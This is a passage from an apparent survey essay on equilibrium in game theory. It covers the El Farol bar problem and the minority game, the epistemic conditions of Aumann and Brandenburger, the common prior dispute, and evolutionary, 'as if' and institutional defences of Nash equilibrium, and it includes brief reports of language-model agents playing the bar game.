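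Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to reward. If 59 people turn up, a forecast of 61 is off by only two but keeps its user at home on a pleasant evening, while a forecast of 5 is far off but leads to the right decision. Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, therefore score rules by whether they led to the right decision.

They also argue that Arthur's main result is trivial. If a rule's forecasts are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 100, its user will go to the bar about 59% of the time, because 60 of those 101 numbers are below 60. So 100 people could average about 59 without learning anything, or even checking how their rules had done. This weakens Arthur's evidence for inductive reasoning and Zambrano's evidence for equilibrium equally, because both set out to explain a mean near 60. Learning helps if the rules are somewhat biased. In simulations by Challet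 and colleagues where people had short memories, average attendance stayed close to the target even when rules picked at random would have sent slightly too many or too few people.

The harder question is whether people can reduce the swings in attendance, which waste places on some nights and overcrowd the bar on others. Physicists study this with the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few fixed strategies and uses the one with the best record. A strategy specifies a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides.

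How well players do depends on how many past rounds they remember. If they remember only a few, there are few possible sequences of past results, and many players react to them by making the same choice. They can then do worse than people who choose at random. Attendance swings least when there are about a third as many sequences as players. For 101 players, this means remembering about five rounds, which gives 32 sequences. Remembering more rounds than that doesn't help any further.

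*Physicists attempt to scale the ivory towers of finance* notes that the swings continue without outside news, contrary to the usual view in economics. But Zambrano cites work on the minority game by Marsili, Challet and Riccardo Zecchina, who found that play converges to a Nash equilibrium if players allow for their own effect on the total, but not if they ignore it.

### Who gets to go

In the bar problem too, it makes a large difference whether players allow for their own effect on attendance. Suppose exactly 59 people go. They all enjoy the evening, and anyone who joined them would be the 60th and make the bar too crowded. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Any 59 of the 100 people will do, which gives about 2 × 10²⁸ such equilibria. Zambrano's prediction game has none only because its players ignore their own effect.

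None of these equilibria determines whether a particular person should go. People can deduce that 59 of them should be at the bar, but not which 59, because they are all in the same position. This is a better argument than Arthur's own for his view that the problem has no deductive solution.

Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, runs into the same difficulty from the other side. He argues that people can deduce an almost perfect forecast, which is simply the attendance at which going out and staying at home are equally attractive. It never changes, whatever happened last week, and it need not be wrong by more than one person. In his view, Arthur's people fail to find it because they only consider forecasts based on past attendance. But anyone who believes this forecast has no preference between going and staying at home, so it comes true only if the right number of people happen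 to go. Böhm accepts that getting them to do so is still a problem. (If people also dislike an empty bar, they can all expect nobody to come, and be exactly right.)

Kets, in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, considers it far from clear that people would reach an equilibrium even if they faced the choice every week. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that they would under one model of learning. His players become more likely to repeat whatever has worked well for them, without making forecasts, and those who stay at home don't find out what the bar was like. Eventually they divide into regulars, who always go, and others who almost never do. This happens because regulars mostly have a good time and keep coming, while people who go only occasionally are disappointed more often than not and give up.

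Arthur's people never settle down like this, so the long-run outcome depends heavily on how people learn. Which outcome they reach also matters a great deal to them. Suppose a pleasant evening is worth 1, an evening at home 0 and a crowded evening −1. With 59 regulars, 59 people get 1 every week and the other 41 get 0. If everyone instead goes with the same probability, they all get 0 on average, because people are willing to randomize only when going is no better than staying at home. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *AI-Farol*, credit Farago and colleagues with the general result that the bar game's Nash equilibria are either unfair or inefficient.

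A noticeboard could avoid both problems by listing 59 names at random each week. Everyone would average 0.59. People on the list would expect a pleasant evening, and anyone not on it would know that going would make the bar too crowded. Like the traffic light, this is a correlated equilibrium, but it requires someone to put up the noticeboard.

### People and language models at the bar

Experiments with people have had a similar mix of success and failure. Zambrano describes a 2002 experiment by Leady in which average attendance was about 60% of the group but play did not approach any equilibrium. The subjects could see some of what the others had done and earned, and they routinely copied the most successful, which made them flock together and left the group worse off. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which people's choices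 swung back and forth, often to extremes, and rarely converged to an equilibrium.

People who play only once have no past attendance to go on. *Norms and anti-coordination* describes a one-shot experiment in which most subjects thought staying home was right and tended to act accordingly. They did not agree about what other people considered right, and they did not base their decisions on it. A personal norm like this lets people choose without having to predict what others will guess.

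In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid where they could move around and talk to their neighbours. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 were inside, though nobody told them the limit or gave them a goal. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12.

Mori and Johnson did not let their models communicate. When four models competed for two places, larger models overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Players tossing coins would overfill it in 31.25%. The runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the researchers assigned to the models, so size may not explain the difference. The larger models included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models. Across all 43 runs, nearly half of the players belonged to a group that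 tried to get in about 85% of the time. Unlike in Arthur's simulation, average attendance did not match the bar's capacity.

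## What players must know for reasoning to lead to equilibrium

People deciding whether to go to El Farol don't know how the others make their forecasts. Epistemic game theory studies what players would have to know or believe about each other for equilibrium to follow. Knowing that the others are rational is usually not enough, and most work in the field is about what else is needed.

### What common knowledge of rationality leaves open

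Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently found that if rationality and the payoffs are common knowledge, players will choose rationalizable actions, but not necessarily an equilibrium.

Repeatedly removing actions that are never a best response sometimes leaves most of a game's actions in place. The table shows Bernheim's example, omitting each player's fourth action, which the process removes.

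| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only equilibrium is Middle and Centre. But Top is a best reply to Right, Right to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left to Top. Row can therefore justify Top by expecting Right, which she can expect if she thinks Column expects Bottom, and so on around the cycle. The same reasoning justifies the other three actions in the cycle, and Middle and Centre justify each other. So all nine combinations are consistent with common knowledge of rationality.

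Bernheim pointed out that both players might prefer to avoid the equilibrium, which pays 3 each. If they chose only corner actions and each outguessed the other half the time, they would average 3.5 each. But a player who thought the other was equally likely to choose either corner action would expect an average of 5 from playing Middle or Centre. Choosing a corner action therefore makes sense only for a player who expects to outguess the other.

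The chain of beliefs can also go on for ever without repeating. In another of Bernheim's examples, which he credits to Mark Machina, two players each name a positive whole number, and the lower number wins. A player who names 1 can never lose. But a player can justify naming 10 by expecting the opponent to name 11, which the opponent could justify by expecting 12, and so on.

### Knowing what the other player will do

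Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the least that players must know to be in equilibrium. They first observed that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each action is a best response to what the others do.

This is close to the definition of equilibrium, but it requires very little trust in other people's reasoning. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate it with a game between Rowena, who picks a row, and Colin, who picks a column.

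| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Rowena plays D and Colin plays d, and each is certain of what the other will do. But Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin knows she will play D, which would make d his best response, and a 50% chance that he considers C and D equally likely. In the second case, c would earn him 1 on average and d only 0.5, so he would be irrational to play d.

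In fact Colin knows that she will play D. Both players are making a best response, so they are in equilibrium, even though Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational and doesn't know that he knows her action. Knowing what the other will do keeps them in this equilibrium, although it is the worse of the two equilibria in definite choices.

### Knowing what the other player expects

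Players usually don't know exactly what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A allows for this uncertainty in two-player games. If the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures about each other's actions are all mutual knowledge, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof begins with any action that Colin thinks Rowena might play. He knows that she is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about his play, so the action must be a best response to that conjecture. The same is true of every action that Rowena thinks Colin might play. Each conjecture therefore gives probability only to best responses to the other, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

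The earlier game with Up and Down shows how this rules out other conjectures. In equilibrium, Row thinks Column will play Left with probability 0.2. Suppose she thinks the probability is 0.4 instead, and Column knows this. She then expects 1.6 from Up and 0.6 from Down, so Column can be sure she will play Up, and his best response is Right. But Row knows his conjecture and knows that he is rational, so she should be certain he will play Right, which contradicts her belief that he will play Left with probability 0.4.

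Theorem A also explains the crash at the crossing without a traffic light, where each driver was wrong about what the other expected. If the first driver had known that the second expected her to stop, she would have known that he would go.

Because the theorem is about players' beliefs, it doesn't determine their actions. Even if Holmes's and Moriarty's conjectures form an equilibrium, each man can get off at either station, and all four combinations are possible.

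### Three or more players

With three players, two of them may have different conjectures about the third, so Theorem B needs stronger conditions. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be *common* knowledge, and the players must have a common prior. Everyone then has the same conjecture about each player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

Players can agree about what each individual is likely to do and still not be in equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if they match; otherwise Colin wins. A third player, Matt, can choose West, which pays him 3 if the other two match and nothing otherwise, or East, which always pays him 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails, independently of each other. West would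 earn Matt 1.5 on average, so he chooses East.

But suppose Matt thinks that Rowena and Colin will match three times out of four. West then earns him 2.25, so he chooses it. He can expect them to match this often while thinking that each of them, taken separately, is equally likely to choose either side, and without suspecting them of colluding. Aumann had earlier given the example of two players who went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may still expect them to act alike.

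All three players then agree that Rowena and Colin are each 50–50 and that Matt will choose West, but this is not an equilibrium. The conditions of Theorem B rule it out. If it is common knowledge that Rowena considers Colin's choice 50–50 whichever side she picks, her choice gives no information about his. Matt starts from the same prior, so he must treat the two choices as independent.

Aumann and Brandenburger show that both conditions are necessary for this argument. Matt can keep his belief if the players lack a common prior, even when all the conjectures are common knowledge. He can also keep it if the players share a prior but the conjectures are not common knowledge, even when everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on for any finite number of steps.

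### What is left of the critics' objection

In a two-player game, it is enough for equilibrium that the players know each other's payoffs, rationality and conjectures, even if neither knows that the other knows. With more players, common knowledge is needed, but only of the conjectures. Critics of equilibrium argue that players cannot count on each other's rationality and so keep guessing about each other's guesses without reaching an answer. Many defenders had also thought that equilibrium depends on common knowledge. Aumann had once written that the analysis of a model is incoherent if the model is not common knowledge, and Brandenburger had expressed a similar view, but they withdrew these claims in 1995.

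Theorem A does still need each player to know that the other is rational. Only the simpler observation about known actions manages without this.

The larger difficulty is that players have to know each other's conjectures. If Holmes knew what Moriarty expected him to do, he would have little left to work out. The handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory* describes results that assume such knowledge as elaborating the textbook idea that equilibrium is "rationality plus correct beliefs", and concludes that strategic reasoning alone cannot lead to equilibrium.

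In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul explain why this condition is stronger than it looks. A player can't be wrong about her own conjecture, so if both players are certain of the same pair of conjectures, both must be right, even though two people can generally be certain of the same thing and both be wrong. Ordinary confidence about what the other person thinks, which both drivers at the crossing had, does not meet this condition.

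In *Epistemic conditions for rationalizability*, Zambrano (2007) shows that even rationalizable play doesn't require common knowledge of anything. It is enough for players to know the payoffs, that everyone is rational, and roughly which actions each of them considers possible. He doesn't claim that these conditions are much easier to satisfy, because mutual knowledge of conjectures is also hard to justify. Bernheim and Pearce had developed rationalizability to avoid assuming that players know what the others will do, and Zambrano's conditions bring back a weaker form of that assumption.

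People at El Farol lack this kind of knowledge, but they may still be in equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players may "blunder" into an equilibrium without knowing much.

### Where players could get this knowledge

Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how a player might know another's conjecture. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are, so she knows what he expects her to do. Aumann and Brandenburger don't want to make too much of this example, and it covers only half of what Theorem A needs, because the salesman must also know what she expects him to do.

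Players could learn what to expect from each other by agreeing on how to play. Bernheim considers players who talk before the game and make a non-binding agreement. If they agree on something other than an equilibrium, at least one of them will have a reason to break the agreement. If they agree on an equilibrium, each can keep to it as long as they expect the others to. They could still doubt each other without being irrational, but Bernheim thinks this is unlikely. He also notes that the negotiation is itself a kind of game, so someone still has to explain how the players reached their agreement.

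Custom can also give players this knowledge without any discussion. If everyone knows that people in a country drive on the right, each driver knows what the others will do and what they expect. The custom doesn't have to be the best one available, as Rowena and Colin's game shows.

Where there is no agreement or custom, one option may still stand out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In his example, two people must meet in New York without having arranged where. Bernheim adds that two locals will probably choose Grand Central Station and two tourists the Empire State Building. But if a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habits, neither place stands out. An equilibrium can also be focal, but only if everyone sees it as the obvious choice. Bernheim considers this a question of psychology, and thinks people may be more inclined to try to outsmart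 each other.

Players have a harder time reasoning their way to an equilibrium when a game has more than one. In a three-player game with two equilibria, one player may think that the other two expect different equilibria. Her best response may then be a strategy that is not part of either equilibrium.

Players might also learn what to expect from past play. Bernheim rejects this as a defence of equilibrium between fully rational players, because if they know that they will meet again, they are playing a different and longer game. (Players with limited foresight may still learn.)

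### From a common prior to correlated equilibrium

Aumann argued in 1987 that if players have a common prior and it is common knowledge that they are all rational, the overall pattern of their play is a correlated equilibrium. The players don't need to know each other's actions or conjectures.

The pattern covers everything the players might do, depending on what information each of them receives. If it were not a correlated equilibrium, some player could gain on average by replacing one action with another. In the game of chicken, for example, she might gain by pushing on whenever her information now leads her to yield. Then in at least one situation where she yields, pushing on would be better given what she knows. But a rational player would already be pushing on in that situation, so the pattern must be a correlated equilibrium. No referee has to recommend actions, because each player's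 own information already guides her choice.

The common prior makes the result much stronger. Without it, players may start from different probabilities for the possible situations, and common knowledge of rationality then allows exactly the rationalizable actions. Dekel and Gul credit this result to Brandenburger and Dekel. To illustrate what can happen without a common prior, Aumann uses a game in which Column pays Row the amount shown.

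| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

With a common prior, rational players choose Top and Left, and Column pays Row 1. Without a common prior, each player can expect to win 3 from the other even when it is common knowledge that both are rational. Row might play Middle because she thinks Column will play Centre with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3. She then expects to win 3, compared with 2 from playing Top. Column might play Centre because he thinks Row will play Bottom with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3, so he also expects to win 3.

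### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann argues that probabilities are less personal than tastes. People ask experts how likely something is, but not what they ought to enjoy, and they criticize each other for wishful thinking. He adds that nearly all economic models with uncertainty assume a common prior, which lets economists study the effects of information separately from other differences in belief. This is a good reason to find the assumption useful, but it doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it.

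Dekel and Gul accept a common prior where there really was an earlier time at which everyone had the same information, as there might have been in an auction where bidders for an oil field have each received a different sample from it. But in many games there was no such time, and the earlier stage is only the theorist's way of describing what the players believe about each other's beliefs. A player at this stage would not know her own strategy, and perhaps not even whether she was rational. Dekel and Gul doubt that anyone is ever in that position, so they don't think Aumann can appeal to what people would believe in it.

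*A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* makes a similar objection to Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an "unavoidable consequence" of Bayesian thinking. If the earlier stage is only a way to describe beliefs, neither the common prior nor Aumann's conclusion has a clear meaning. If the stage is real, the theory is no longer Bayesian and also requires players to have beliefs about their own actions.

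One reply is to define the common prior without an earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996) treats it as a condition on players' current beliefs. Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990) reaches correlated equilibrium with a weaker form of the assumption, which requires that the players as a group leave an outsider no opportunity for arbitrage, or sure profit.

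The two players who each expect to win 3 give an outsider such an opportunity. The outsider could charge each of them 2 to play, and both would pay. Whatever happened, the outsider would make 4 and the players together would lose 4. This gives the assumption a clear meaning without requiring anyone to imagine a time before the players knew anything. But each player still expects to come out ahead, so it isn't obvious why either should care that the group is certain to lose.

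Aumann's result also requires players to know their own beliefs. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* has an example of what can go wrong if they don't. In it, three situations are equally likely. Row knows which one she is in, and plays Up in the first and third and Down in the second. Column always plays Left, which earns him 3 against Down and nothing against Up. Right would earn him 2 against Up and nothing against Down.

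Column recognizes the second situation, but in the first and third he thinks he might well be in the second. He therefore always considers Down at least as likely as Up, so Left is a best response in all three situations. But Left earns him only 1 on average over the three, while Right would earn 4/3, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. If Column knew his own beliefs, he would notice in the first and third situations that he was unsure, and conclude that he could not be in the second. The paper gives weaker conditions under which Aumann's result still holds, but also describes this dependence on self-knowledge as a difficulty for the common prior.

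Economists still build on the assumption. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) extends it to events that players had assigned zero probability. After seeing such an event, players still take their new beliefs from a shared set of probabilities.

### Recent attempts to assume less

Another way to support equilibrium is to set conditions on a theory of games and ask which theories meet them. Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, proves that only Nash equilibrium satisfies four such conditions. Two are about individual rationality. If every player has a dominant strategy, playing those strategies must be a solution, and strictly dominated strategies must not affect the solutions. The other two require solutions to be consistent when actions are removed or added. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) takes a similar approach to correlated equilibrium.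 These conditions give an analyst a reason to use equilibrium, but they don't explain how a player would form the right expectations.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, stay closer to the players. They consider ways of deciding which actions are plausible, both in a game and in every smaller game that results from removing actions. They impose two conditions:

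- *Rationality:* all of a player's plausible actions must be best responses to one and the same conjecture.
- *Inheritance:* plausible actions must stay plausible after implausible ones are removed.

In almost all two-player games with exactly opposed interests, only one set of judgments meets both conditions. Under those judgments, the plausible actions are the ones that players choose with positive probability in equilibrium. The result does not determine how often players choose each one.

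The rationality condition is stricter than the one used in rationalizability, which allows a different conjecture for each action. In Bernheim's game, Row can justify Top by expecting Right and Bottom by expecting Left. But no single conjecture makes both best responses, because Top and Bottom do equally well only if Left and Right are equally likely, and then Middle does better than either.

Neither player has to know that the other is rational, but Brandl and Brandt's argument does require both to understand the inheritance condition in the same way. The argument also works less well when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, because some of these games have no set of judgments that meets both conditions and others have several. Rowena and Colin's game has three, which correspond to both players choosing their first action, both choosing their second, or both mixing. Brandl and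 Brandt leave the choice among them to convention.

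## Defences of equilibrium that do not need perfect reasoners

Aumann and Brandenburger showed how much players need to know about each other for reasoning alone to lead them to equilibrium. Many economists accept that people seldom know that much or reason that well, but still use equilibrium analysis. Some think experience or competition can lead players to equilibrium instead. Others think the analysis is useful even where it predicts badly.

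### Nash's population reading

Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Neither appeared in the article he published a year later, and Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, thinks the editors probably wanted to save space. One interpretation concerns perfect reasoners who play once, and it relies on the argument that reason must lead them to equilibrium. Sugden later criticized this argument for assuming from the start that a unique rational solution exists.

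The other interpretation, which Nash called "mass action", remained largely unknown for decades. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes it at length. Nash imagined a large population of people for each role in the game. Each time the game is played, one person is drawn at random from each population. These people may know little about the game and have no inclination for complex reasoning, but they learn the payoff of each action from experience. Nash also assumed that the share of each population choosing each action is stable. People who know the payoffs will use only the best actions. So every action in use is a best response to what the other populations do on average, and the shares form an equilibrium.

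In the earlier game with Up and Down, half the Row players might always play Up and half always Down, while a fifth of the Column players always play Left. Row players then average 0.8 from either action and have no reason to change. Nobody randomizes or needs to know the other side's payoffs. If the share playing Left rose from 0.2 to 0.3, Row players would average 1.2 from Up and 0.7 from Down, so they would start switching to Up. Column players would then do better with Right, and the share playing Left would fall again. But such corrections can overshoot, and Nash assumed stable shares without showing how they would come about.

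At the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, the economist Jörgen Weibull showed that whether stable behaviour is an equilibrium depends on how people adapt. If they tend to move towards actions that do better than average, including ones that nobody is using yet, behaviour can stop changing only at an equilibrium. It can also stop changing outside an equilibrium if people only copy each other.

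This can happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always gives a player 1 more than cooperating, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. But in a population where everyone cooperates, copying others never leads anyone to defect. Once a few people defect by mistake, they get more than the rest, so others copy them and the average payoff falls from 3 towards 1. Weibull showed that in populations of imitators, any state that is stable against small disturbances like this one must be an equilibrium.

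Many games are not played repeatedly by a large population. Two governments negotiating a peace treaty, for example, cannot learn from thousands of earlier rounds. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, accepts that the learning argument requires people to have played the same game before, or similar games that taught them something useful. Where they have, he considers learning a better justification for equilibrium than focal points or agreements made before play. In his view, a community settles into equilibrium when its members are "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior".

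### Evolutionary stability

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price arrived at a similar idea in 1973, at first without noticing the connection with Nash. In their setting, animals inherit their strategies, and payoffs measure how many surviving offspring they have. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any small enough group using a different strategy does worse. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, gives an equivalent definition in two parts:

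1. The strategy is a best response to itself.
2. If another strategy is an equally good response to it, the original does better against that other strategy than the other strategy does against itself.

The first part means that two players who both use the strategy are in a Nash equilibrium. The second part rules out some equilibria. In Rowena and Colin's game, both players get 2 if they both choose C, 1 if they both choose D, and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium, each chooses C a third of the time. If a population behaved like this, a few newcomers who always chose C would do as well as the existing players against existing players and better than them against newcomers, so they would spread.

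Everyone choosing D is evolutionarily stable, although everyone would be better off if everyone chose C. Newcomers who choose C do worse than the rest unless they make up more than a third of the population. Selection can therefore keep a population in an equilibrium that is bad for all its members.

*Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) connects this kind of stability with Nash's population reading. It shows that the mixed equilibria of games with two players and two actions each have a counterpart in a finite population only if they meet a slightly weaker stability condition. Suppose 10 of 30 people choose C and 20 choose D. Nobody plays against herself, so each of the 10 faces only 9 others who choose C, and would do better by switching to D.

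Natural selection is also less reliable than this account suggests. In the 1960s geneticists found that when two genes together determine a trait, average fitness can fall, because sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations. Peter Hammerstein and Reinhard Selten replied, in their contribution to the volume by Kuhn and colleagues, that this result leaves out new mutations. They compared evolution to a streetcar that may stop many times before the terminus. A population can settle for a while in a state that is not an equilibrium, until a mutation moves it on. They proved that in a standard two-gene model, only a Nash equilibrium can be the terminus.

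Weibull suggests thinking of an evolutionarily stable strategy among people as a convention that small groups gain nothing by breaking. The definition does not explain how a population comes to have the convention, and many games have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

### Behaving "as if"

Economists used a looser version of this argument long before they took up evolutionary game theory. Armen Alchian defended a form of it in 1950, and Milton Friedman soon gave the best-known version. He argued that only firms that maximize profit survive in the long run, so economists can treat firms as if they had calculated the best course, however their managers decide.

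In a weaker sense, people act "as if" they are maximizing when their choices match those that would maximize some utility function, a formula that scores each option. Rubinstein describes a consumer who always spends a fixed fraction of her budget on each of two goods, whatever they cost. She may be following a rule of thumb, but she buys exactly what she would if she were maximizing a certain utility function. Simon's satisficer takes the first option that is good enough. If she always considers options in the same order, her choices are consistent and some utility function describes them, but she may regularly miss options that would serve her better. The argument from survival works only if people do well by the standard that determines who survives, and consistent choices don't guarantee that.

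Weibull imagines an economist giving the "as if" defence to a sceptical friend, who asks why economists don't prove it by finding the conditions under which it holds. Weibull says that evolutionary game theory tries to do this, and that behaviour outside equilibrium sometimes survives.

Simon's example of two firms shows how competition can favour departures from equilibrium. The price is 120 minus the firms' total output, and in equilibrium each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If one firm raises its output to 50, the price falls to 30, so that firm earns 1,500 and its rival earns 1,200. If investors back the more profitable firm, or other firms copy it, they will favour the one that raised its output. Friedman's argument was about markets in which firms don't affect each other in this way.

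In *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?*, Güth and Kliemt (2004) object that "as if" maximization doesn't explain behaviour. If people who never calculate act as though they had, that is surprising and itself needs explaining. They quote an early version of the defence by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that a peasant sells his calf as cunningly as a stockbroker sells his shares. He added that this holds only where long experience has eliminated poorly adapted behaviour.

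A defender can answer that selection and learning explain behaviour, and that equilibrium conveniently describes where they lead. But this defence covers only familiar situations in which mistakes have consequences. Arthur's objection was mainly about complicated situations, where people may never have had the chance to learn what works.

### Rules that work on average

In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann tries to explain why people often behave as if they were maximizing, and why they sometimes don't. He contrasts act rationality, which is choosing the best act in each situation, with rule rationality, which is following the rule that works best on the whole in situations of that kind. People seldom choose such rules consciously. They acquire them through evolution or learning, and often follow them because of a feeling such as hunger or pride.

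Aumann uses the distinction to reconcile the work of the two winners of the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. Daniel Kahneman found that people make systematic errors, while Vernon Smith found that prices in laboratory markets came very close to what economic theory predicts. In Aumann's view both were right, because Smith studied the usual case and Kahneman studied the exceptions.

Aumann's main example is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide $100 with a stranger they will never meet again. If the stranger accepts, they divide the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Most proposers offer at least $35, and the responders accept. Some offer only $20, which responders usually refuse, though $20 is better than nothing. Aumann argues that responders follow the rule "Don't let people kick you in the stomach", which they enforce through pride and anger.

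Suppose that when a person refuses a low offer of $20, the other side comes back with $40 nine times out of ten and makes no second offer the tenth time. Always refusing earns $36 on average, compared with $20 for always accepting and $38 for accepting only when there will be no second offer. The rule of always refusing therefore earns only $2 less per deal than perfect judgment, and the person does not have to tell the cases apart. In an experiment where there is never a second offer, the same person would earn nothing and look foolish.

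The weakness of this account is that almost any behaviour can be the best rule for some set of situations, if the theorist may choose the set after seeing the behaviour. Güth and Kliemt similarly criticise economists who explain the refusals by adding a dislike of inequality to people's payoffs. They argue that, without separate evidence for this dislike, the explanation is like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

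Experiments can test rule rationality, however. If it is correct, mistakes should be most common in unfamiliar or artificial situations and become rarer as people get used to those situations. Mailath cites the economists Andrew Postlewaite and Larry Samuelson, who similarly point out that everyday life has no one-shot games or truly final offers, so the rules people bring into the laboratory will work badly until they adjust.

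On Aumann's account, equilibrium does not predict how people play a single game in the laboratory. A responder who refuses $20 is not making a best response if payoffs are measured in money. To defend equilibrium, an economist would have to analyse the whole range of dealings for which the rule developed.

### Myerson's argument from institutions

Aumann argues that the financial crisis of 2008 happened because borrowers, loan officers and bank executives responded rationally to bad incentives. If he is right, the remedy was to change the incentives, and teaching them to reason better would not have helped.

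Myerson's general case for assuming rationality depends on the same distinction. He gives three reasons why economists keep an assumption that experiments contradict. The first is that nobody has yet developed an accurate and workable theory of human foolishness. The second is that people come closer to perfect rationality in the long run and when the stakes are high. The third, which he finds more compelling, is that economists want to evaluate institutions and proposed reforms as well as predict behaviour.

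Suppose a model predicts that people will do badly under some institution, but assumes that they misunderstand their situation or fail to pursue their own interests. The harm might then be a reason to reform the institution or to educate the people. If the model instead assumes that everyone understands the situation and acts in their own interest, the harm can only be blamed on the institution. Myerson regards Nash equilibrium as the general form of this assumption, because in any other outcome at least one person could do better just by learning to pursue their own interests more effectively.

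The prisoner's dilemma fits this argument well. Two players who defect get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating, and neither can improve on that by reasoning better. They need a different institution, such as a court that enforces agreements to cooperate.

The argument works less well when the problem is a wrong expectation. Two drivers who crash because each expects the other to stop are not in equilibrium, since either would have stopped if they had known what the other would do. By Myerson's test, they need better information, but an institution such as a traffic light can provide it.

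Some institutions fail only because people make mistakes. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Nobody can do better than to bid what the object is worth to them. Someone who values a painting at $50 and bids $60, for example, will lose $5 if the next-highest bid is $55. In a rising auction, the price goes up until only one bidder is left, and nobody can do better than to stay in until the price reaches their value. Perfect reasoners would produce the same winner and price in both auctions. But Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, cites an observation by the economist Shengwu Li that people tend to bid correctly in the rising auction, while most don't bid their true value in the sealed one.

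Li argues that the best strategy is easier to recognize in the rising auction. At a price of $30, dropping out gets the bidder nothing, and staying in until $50 cannot leave her worse off than dropping out. With sealed bids, she has to compare how bids of $50 and $60 would fare against everything the others might do. An analysis that assumes perfect bidders cannot show why the rising auction is better. Educating the bidders might also solve the problem, but an economist needs to know what mistakes people make to choose between education and a new auction.

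An institution can even work only because people reason imperfectly. Rubinstein describes a model he developed with Jacob Glazer, in which a college wants to admit only applicants with consistent preferences among three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. An applicant who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* should fail. The college asks about each pair and publishes four conditions that the answers must meet. Two of them rule out circular preferences, and the other two are these:

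- If you prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*, you must prefer *c* to *b*.
- If you prefer *c* to both *a* and *b*, you must prefer *a* to *b*.

Applicants whose true answers break a condition try to cheat by changing the one answer that the condition specifies. The applicant with circular preferences therefore claims to prefer *a* to *c*. Her answers now rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, which breaks the first condition, so she gives up. An applicant whose true ranking is that one also breaks the condition, but he can pass by changing one answer. A perfect reasoner with circular preferences would submit a ranking that meets all four conditions. The test would therefore fail under Myerson's method, even though it works on applicants who cheat in this limited way. Glazer and Rubinstein found experimental evidence that many people start from the truth and change an answer like this.

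Myerson's argument supports using Nash equilibrium to look for problems in institutions that better reasoning would not fix. He doesn't claim that it should be the only basis for studying institutions. His argument gives no reason to expect that people will behave as the analysis assumes, or that an institution without such problems will work.

Equilibrium analysis can also be useful for criticizing arguments. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, think economists should recognize this purpose alongside prediction. Suppose someone argues that fishing fleets will limit their catch voluntarily because they would all benefit. If the fleets face a prisoner's dilemma, the argument leaves out each fleet's reason to catch more, even if they do limit their catch.

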